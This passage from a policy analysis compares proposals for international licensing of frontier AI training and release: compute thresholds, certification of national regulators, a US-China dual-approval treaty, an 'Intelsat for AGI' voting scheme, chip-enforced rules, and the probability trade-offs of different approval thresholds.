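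Training computation does not measure every way to make AI more capable. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one (distillation) or divide a project among several sites that each report only part of it. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that the growing use of computation after training could make their draft less effective if governments wait too long to adopt something like it.

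The figures are also hard to check. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers to report their own computation. Chips with secure built-in meters could help, but Ansari cites an estimate that companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years to deploy enough of them. Until then, the effect of a vote to lower the threshold would depend mostly on companies reporting that they had crossed it.

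The way operations are counted can change how much computation a cap allows. Chips can do faster, less precise arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. If regulators counted each 8-bit operation as half an operation, a developer could do 2 × 10²⁴ of them under a cap of 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues count each as a full operation, and under their proposal any Council member could veto a change to that definition. In the EU, the Commission explains how to count in guidelines, which the Parliament and the Council have no right to object to. A government that cares about the threshold should also ask for a say over the counting rules.

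The alternatives to a compute threshold also have problems. Scholefield and colleagues report that there is no standard way to measure the quality of training data and that a model's design is hard to quantify. The number of parameters, the adjustable values in a model, tends to rise with training computation but is harder to monitor. Regulating capabilities directly would be better in principle, and Scher and colleagues say they would prefer it. But nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, so a limit on capabilities may come too late for a treaty meant to prevent the training.

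FLOP is easier to defend as a way of choosing which models to examine. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty in which crossing a compute threshold leads to audits of the model and of the developer's security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Setting the threshold somewhat too low would lead to unnecessary audits instead of an unnecessary ban, so governments would have less reason to fight over each revision. They might still demand a veto over pauses.

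## Who could license frontier AI training and release

A compute threshold determines which AI models need permission, but someone still has to decide whether to grant it. Regulators could decide before training, when they can judge only the developer's plans and security, or before release, when they can test the finished model. But someone could steal the finished model, or misuse it inside the company, before regulators decide.

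No international body licenses frontier AI training or release yet. Researchers have proposed four ways to organise licensing: national regulators could decide under international supervision, the United States and China could jointly approve each training run, a joint project could do the most advanced training itself, or AI chips could enforce rules that governments had signed.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

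*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries after checking that their rules and enforcement were good enough. National regulators would apply shared minimum standards to their own companies. The organisation would follow the model of existing bodies for aviation, shipping and anti-money-laundering.

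Certified countries would enforce the standards through trade. They would ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to those countries. Certification could require a country to impose both bans. A government reluctant to penalise an uncertified country would then risk losing its own certification, so it could not easily leave enforcement to others.

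*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes how national licensing could work. Companies would first have to notify their government of a planned frontier training run. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually they might need approval before starting. The assessment could be a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those regulators require for nuclear power plants. Regulators could decide separately on release after independent tests, and could require more tests or safeguards first. Countries without a certified regulatory system would be unable to import advanced chips.

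Certification leaves each government in charge of its own licences. If the British regulator approves a training run that France considers reckless, France has no vote on it, and the international organisation cannot stop it. The organisation can only withdraw Britain's certificate, which would be a drastic response to one bad decision by an otherwise competent regulator.

The threat would also work much better against some countries than others. Many steps in the supply chain for advanced chips depend on only one to three companies, so a country that has to import chips could lose a great deal. The threat would be weaker against the United States, because American companies design most of these chips and because other countries would hurt themselves by banning every product that relied on American AI.

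The voting rule would matter most when the organisation judged a powerful member. If it had 30 members and needed 20 votes for any decision about certificates, 11 countries could block one. They could protect a lax regulator if its certificate lasted until members voted to withdraw it, or end the certificate if it expired every three years unless members voted to renew it. Governments with large AI industries would presumably want certificates that last, while their neighbours might prefer ones that expire. Trager and colleagues want both frontier and non-frontier states on the board, along with technical experts and civil society groups.

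National licensing helps to protect secrets, because companies would deal mainly with their own regulator. Countries that lacked the staff to monitor companies could ask the international organisation to do it for them. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, add that the scheme could begin with a few major countries.

The proposal excludes systems that governments build for military or intelligence purposes, on the expectation that these will need different rules. This probably makes the proposal easier to accept, but a government could escape the standards by moving a project to its defence ministry.

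### Two signatures for every run

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require permission for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The developer's government would report the run to the treaty's technical staff, with the training code, the data and an estimate of the computation. Inspectors from the United States and China would then check at the data centre that the developer was using only approved techniques. The run could start only after both countries' inspectors agreed in writing, and either could refuse or ask for changes.

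The United States and China would thus each have an assent right over every such run in the treaty's territory. A French company would need American and Chinese signatures to train a model with 10²³ FLOP, while France would have no say over a similar run in Texas. If the Chinese inspectors did nothing, the French run could not start.

The United States and China could also withhold their signatures as leverage. China might hold up ten American runs until the United States approved ten Chinese ones. This could keep both sides reasonable, since each would regularly need the other's permission. But a crisis over trade or Taiwan could stop licensing altogether. The technical staff could adopt a presumption in favour of runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving vehicles, but it would cover only the staff's own approval, so the inspectors could apparently still refuse.

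If monitoring reveals worrying capabilities during a training run, the technical staff can order a pause, but the United States and China can each veto the staff's decisions. On a literal reading, the United States could therefore keep an American run going by vetoing the pause, even though it had needed China's agreement to start the run. It would be safer to let a pause stand until both countries agreed to lift it.

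Scher and colleagues say much less about release. They focus on preventing the training of dangerous models because controlling how people use an existing model would require more invasive measures.

### Could a country block an inspection of itself?

A developer that expects a refusal may train in secret, so licensing depends on being able to inspect suspicious sites. Under Article X of Scher and colleagues' draft, any party can request a challenge inspection, but the two-member Executive Council must approve it by consensus. Neither Article X nor Article III, which covers the Council's voting, excludes the accused country from the decision. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection of its own territory. Even if the Council approved an inspection, the accused country would have to approve the inspectors.

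The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem by barring both the accuser and the accused from voting, but in a Council of two that would leave nobody to decide. If only the accused had to stand aside, the accuser would decide alone. This might be acceptable, because the draft already limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country. Similarly, the New START treaty on nuclear weapons gave the United States and Russia up to 18 inspections a year each, and neither needed the other's consent to choose a site from the agreed categories.

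If one country blocked an inspection, the other would still have other sources of information. Both countries would run their own verification programmes, and the technical staff would have to give both everything it collected. Whistleblowers would have a right to protection, and governments would offer them asylum.

Article XII also lets a party with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence take "Protective Actions" as a last resort, without the Council's permission. These could include sabotage or military strikes on data centres. The Council would review the action afterwards, but if condemning it required consensus, the country that had acted could block the condemnation. The United States and China might both be safer if they gave up the power to refuse inspections, since a refusal could prompt the other side to attack.

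Other countries would have even less protection. The Council could amend the treaty without a vote by the other parties. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips. Even then, the remaining parties could take Protective Actions against it if they believed it was trying to build superintelligence.

### Voting in "Intelsat for AGI"

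Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a self-described work in progress, proposes that governments build artificial general intelligence (AGI) together. It defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The project, called Intelsat for AGI, would hire one or more companies to develop AGI. Members would need the project's approval to train any other model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, and would have to let the project verify that the model could not meaningfully automate AI research.

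The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus countries essential to chip production, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Votes would depend on equity. The United States would hold 52%, and the eight other founders would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that had not trained frontier models without permission or attacked members. The project would sell the remaining 23% to other countries, companies and individuals.

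Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or publish its weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Forethought's list of major decisions does not include approving another developer's training run, so the United States could apparently license training by itself. It would need other founders' support to release the project's own models.

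With 52% of the votes, the United States could block any major decision. The support it would need from others to pass one depends on who can vote. Companies and individuals would get no votes. The proposal does not settle whether countries in good standing could vote without joining the project.

| Who votes, besides the founders | Votes in total | US share | Share of all nine founders |
|---|---|---|---|
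| Countries hold all the other equity, and all of them vote | 100 | 52.0% | 67.0% |
| As above, but countries in good standing do not vote with their 10% | 90 | 57.8% | 74.4% |
| Companies hold the 23%, and countries in good standing vote | 77 | 67.5% | 87.0% |
| Nobody | 67 | 77.6% | 100% |

If all the equity carries votes, the nine founders together only just reach two thirds. If a founder with even half a percent of the votes disagreed, the others would need outside support. But if companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes and could reach two thirds alone. It could also do so before the project had sold any of the 23%, if unsold equity did not count.

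The requirement that two thirds of the founders agree is therefore the main limit on American power. The United States would need the support of five of the eight others, and any four founders could block a major decision however small their shares. Yet the draft treaty in Forethought's appendix omits this requirement and requires only two thirds of the votes. Under that text, the United States might be able to decide alone when to publish the weights of the most capable model in the world. The original Intelsat guarded against this kind of control by requiring a fixed number of votes on top of the largest member's.

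Forethought also proposes giving the leaders of all the founding countries access to kill switches in the project's data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two thirds agreed. These controls are meant to protect the other founders if the United States tried to seize the project. If one country could use a kill switch alone, New Zealand would have a stronger veto than its votes gave it. But half the computing power would be in the United States, and a government that controlled the buildings might find a way to disable the switches.

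The smaller founders might accept these terms because the alternative could be an American project in which they had no votes. The United States might accept them to share the cost and secure its supply of chips. China has much less reason to cooperate. Forethought's plan is to encourage China to join, but not as a founder. The existing members would decide whether it was in good standing and, if it was not, cut it off from AI-related trade. Scher and colleagues' draft would give China a veto, which makes it a more plausible basis for a treaty meant to bind China as well.

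### Rules built into chips

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers enforcing the rules in hardware. A tamper-resistant processor attached to each AI chip would check what the chip was doing. It could, for example, block the training of a model above a compute threshold unless the model passed certain safety checks. This technology, known as flexHEG, would let governments approve the rules in advance instead of voting on each training run.

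In the basic version, chips would accept a rule change only if every member of a small group of approvers had signed it cryptographically. The approvers, probably major states or blocs, would each have a veto. Aarne and Petrie also discuss requiring only *k* of *n* votes. If the chips required six of nine, for example, four approvers could block a change. (Aarne and Petrie give the number needed to block as *n* − *k*, or three, but the other six could then still approve the change.) They expect powerful states to insist on a veto, because a majority could otherwise write rules that throttled a type of chip or model used mainly by one country.

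Aarne and Petrie would make each set of rules expire, perhaps after three months, so that chip owners could not avoid new rules by never installing them. When a set expired, the chips would lock unless their owners had installed new rules or the approvers had extended the old ones. Extensions would keep the chips running when the approvers could not agree on new rules, but they would also let one government keep outdated rules in place by vetoing new ones.

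If all the approvers had to sign an extension, one government could threaten to shut down everyone's chips by refusing. If one signature were enough, a government could agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. Requiring a majority reduces both risks, but with only three approvers, any two could still refuse to sign until the third made concessions.

Chips with expired rules could switch to a fallback ruleset instead of locking. The fallback would always allow small computations and might allow most uses other than frontier research. Governments could then accept *k*-of-*n* voting more easily, since a country that rejected the new rules could use the fallback. But Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major power would accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely. They also expect the fallback to be very difficult to build into early versions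 of the technology.

When chips enforce an agreement, a government will find it harder to break its promises suddenly, because it cannot rewrite the rules alone. It could leave gradually by producing chips without the mechanism, but this would give others time to react. The greater danger is that one country secretly finds a way around the protections. It could then refuse to sign any changes, while everyone else remained bound by the old rules. Partly for this reason, Aarne and Petrie think an agreement in which chips only verify compliance would probably be more stable. If one side cheated, the other could respond immediately.

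Checks built into chips would also be a poor way to decide whether a model is safe to release, because the harm often depends on what people do with the model's answers, which a chip cannot check. Governments could instead require each chip to have an operating licence, which they could withhold from dangerous users. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a signature from any one of several major states could be enough to license a chip. This would prevent a single hostile government from disabling a company's chips, but it would also let a reckless company keep its chips running with the approval of one friendly government.

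### How many approvals should a licence need?

The proposals put the power to approve or refuse in very different places.

| Design | Who permits a training run | Who permits a release |
|---|---|---|
| Certified national systems | The national regulator | The national regulator |
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China, both in writing | No equivalent approval |
| Intelsat for AGI | The project, apparently by simple majority | Two thirds of the votes and six of nine founders |
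| flexHEG, basic version | The chips, under rules that every approver has signed | The same rules, as far as chips can check them |

Requiring more approvals stops more dangerous runs, but also more safe ones. Suppose nine governments vote independently on each application, with one vote each. Each government has a 90% chance of approving a safe run and a 50% chance of approving a dangerous one. The chance that all nine approve is 39% for a safe run (0.9⁹) and 0.2% for a dangerous one (0.5⁹). If six approvals are enough, the chance of a licence is the sum of the chances of getting exactly six, seven, eight and nine approvals.

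The last column of the table shows how many more safe runs the stricter rule blocks for each extra dangerous run it stops, compared with the rule in the row above. The figures are for a case where one application in ten is dangerous.

| Approvals needed | Safe run gets a licence | Dangerous run gets a licence | Safe runs lost per extra dangerous run stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 99.9% | 50% | – |
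| 6 of 9 | 99% | 25% | 0.3 |
| 7 of 9 | 95% | 9% | 2.4 |
| 8 of 9 | 77% | 2% | 22 |
| 9 of 9 | 39% | 0.2% | 198 |

Requiring seven approvals instead of six blocks few additional safe runs. But requiring nine instead of eight is worthwhile only if stopping one dangerous run justifies giving up about 200 safe ones. That may be reasonable if a dangerous run could cause a global catastrophe, but it would be hard to justify for a model whose worst likely effect was more online fraud.

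Real governments would not vote independently, because they would often rely on the same tests, perhaps supplied by the developer, and allies would follow one another. Suppose the nine governments form three blocs of three that always vote together. Unanimity then lets through 12.5% of dangerous runs instead of 0.2%, while a six-of-nine rule lets through 50% instead of 25%. If all nine relied on a single assessment, they would approve half of the dangerous runs under any rule. Paying for several independent assessments could therefore improve safety more than adding another veto.

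Governments may also vote for reasons unrelated to safety. If one of the nine always voted against a rival's companies, those companies could never get a licence under unanimity, but if six approvals were enough, their safe runs would still pass 96% of the time. The voting rule may also affect how governments vote. When any member can stop a run, each has less reason to study the application carefully, because it can hope another will find the problem.

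A second vote before release would help. With the same independent votes and a six-of-nine rule each time, a dangerous model would get both licences about 6% of the time, while a safe one would get both 98% of the time. Governments would probably do better than this at the second vote, since they could test the finished model. But the developer would still have the model after a refusal, so governments that worried about theft or secret use would need a strict rule for the first vote.

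### What governments have accepted

Governments have accepted far less than any of these designs requires. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all...* (2026), but a briefing does not commit any government to act. Any permanent member could veto a later attempt by the Council to create a licensing body.

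The United States opposes a global regulator. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that his government rejected efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI. Scher and colleagues' draft conflicts most with this position because it would let Chinese inspectors stop American training runs. Intelsat for AGI would be easier to defend in Washington because the United States would have most of the votes. Certification would leave licensing to American regulators, but the government would still have to let an international organisation judge them.

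China has been more open to an international organisation, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. But a government can support such cooperation without letting foreigners decide what its companies may train.

The United States and China have at least agreed to talk about AI. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned to hold their next exchange by November.

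The channel could give each government information, and the dialogue lets each be heard, but neither lets a government stop the other's training runs. As early steps towards their treaty, Scher and colleagues also propose secure channels between American and Chinese officials and mutual notification before major training runs and deployments. Advance notice would go further than an incident channel, because a government would hear about a run while it could still object.
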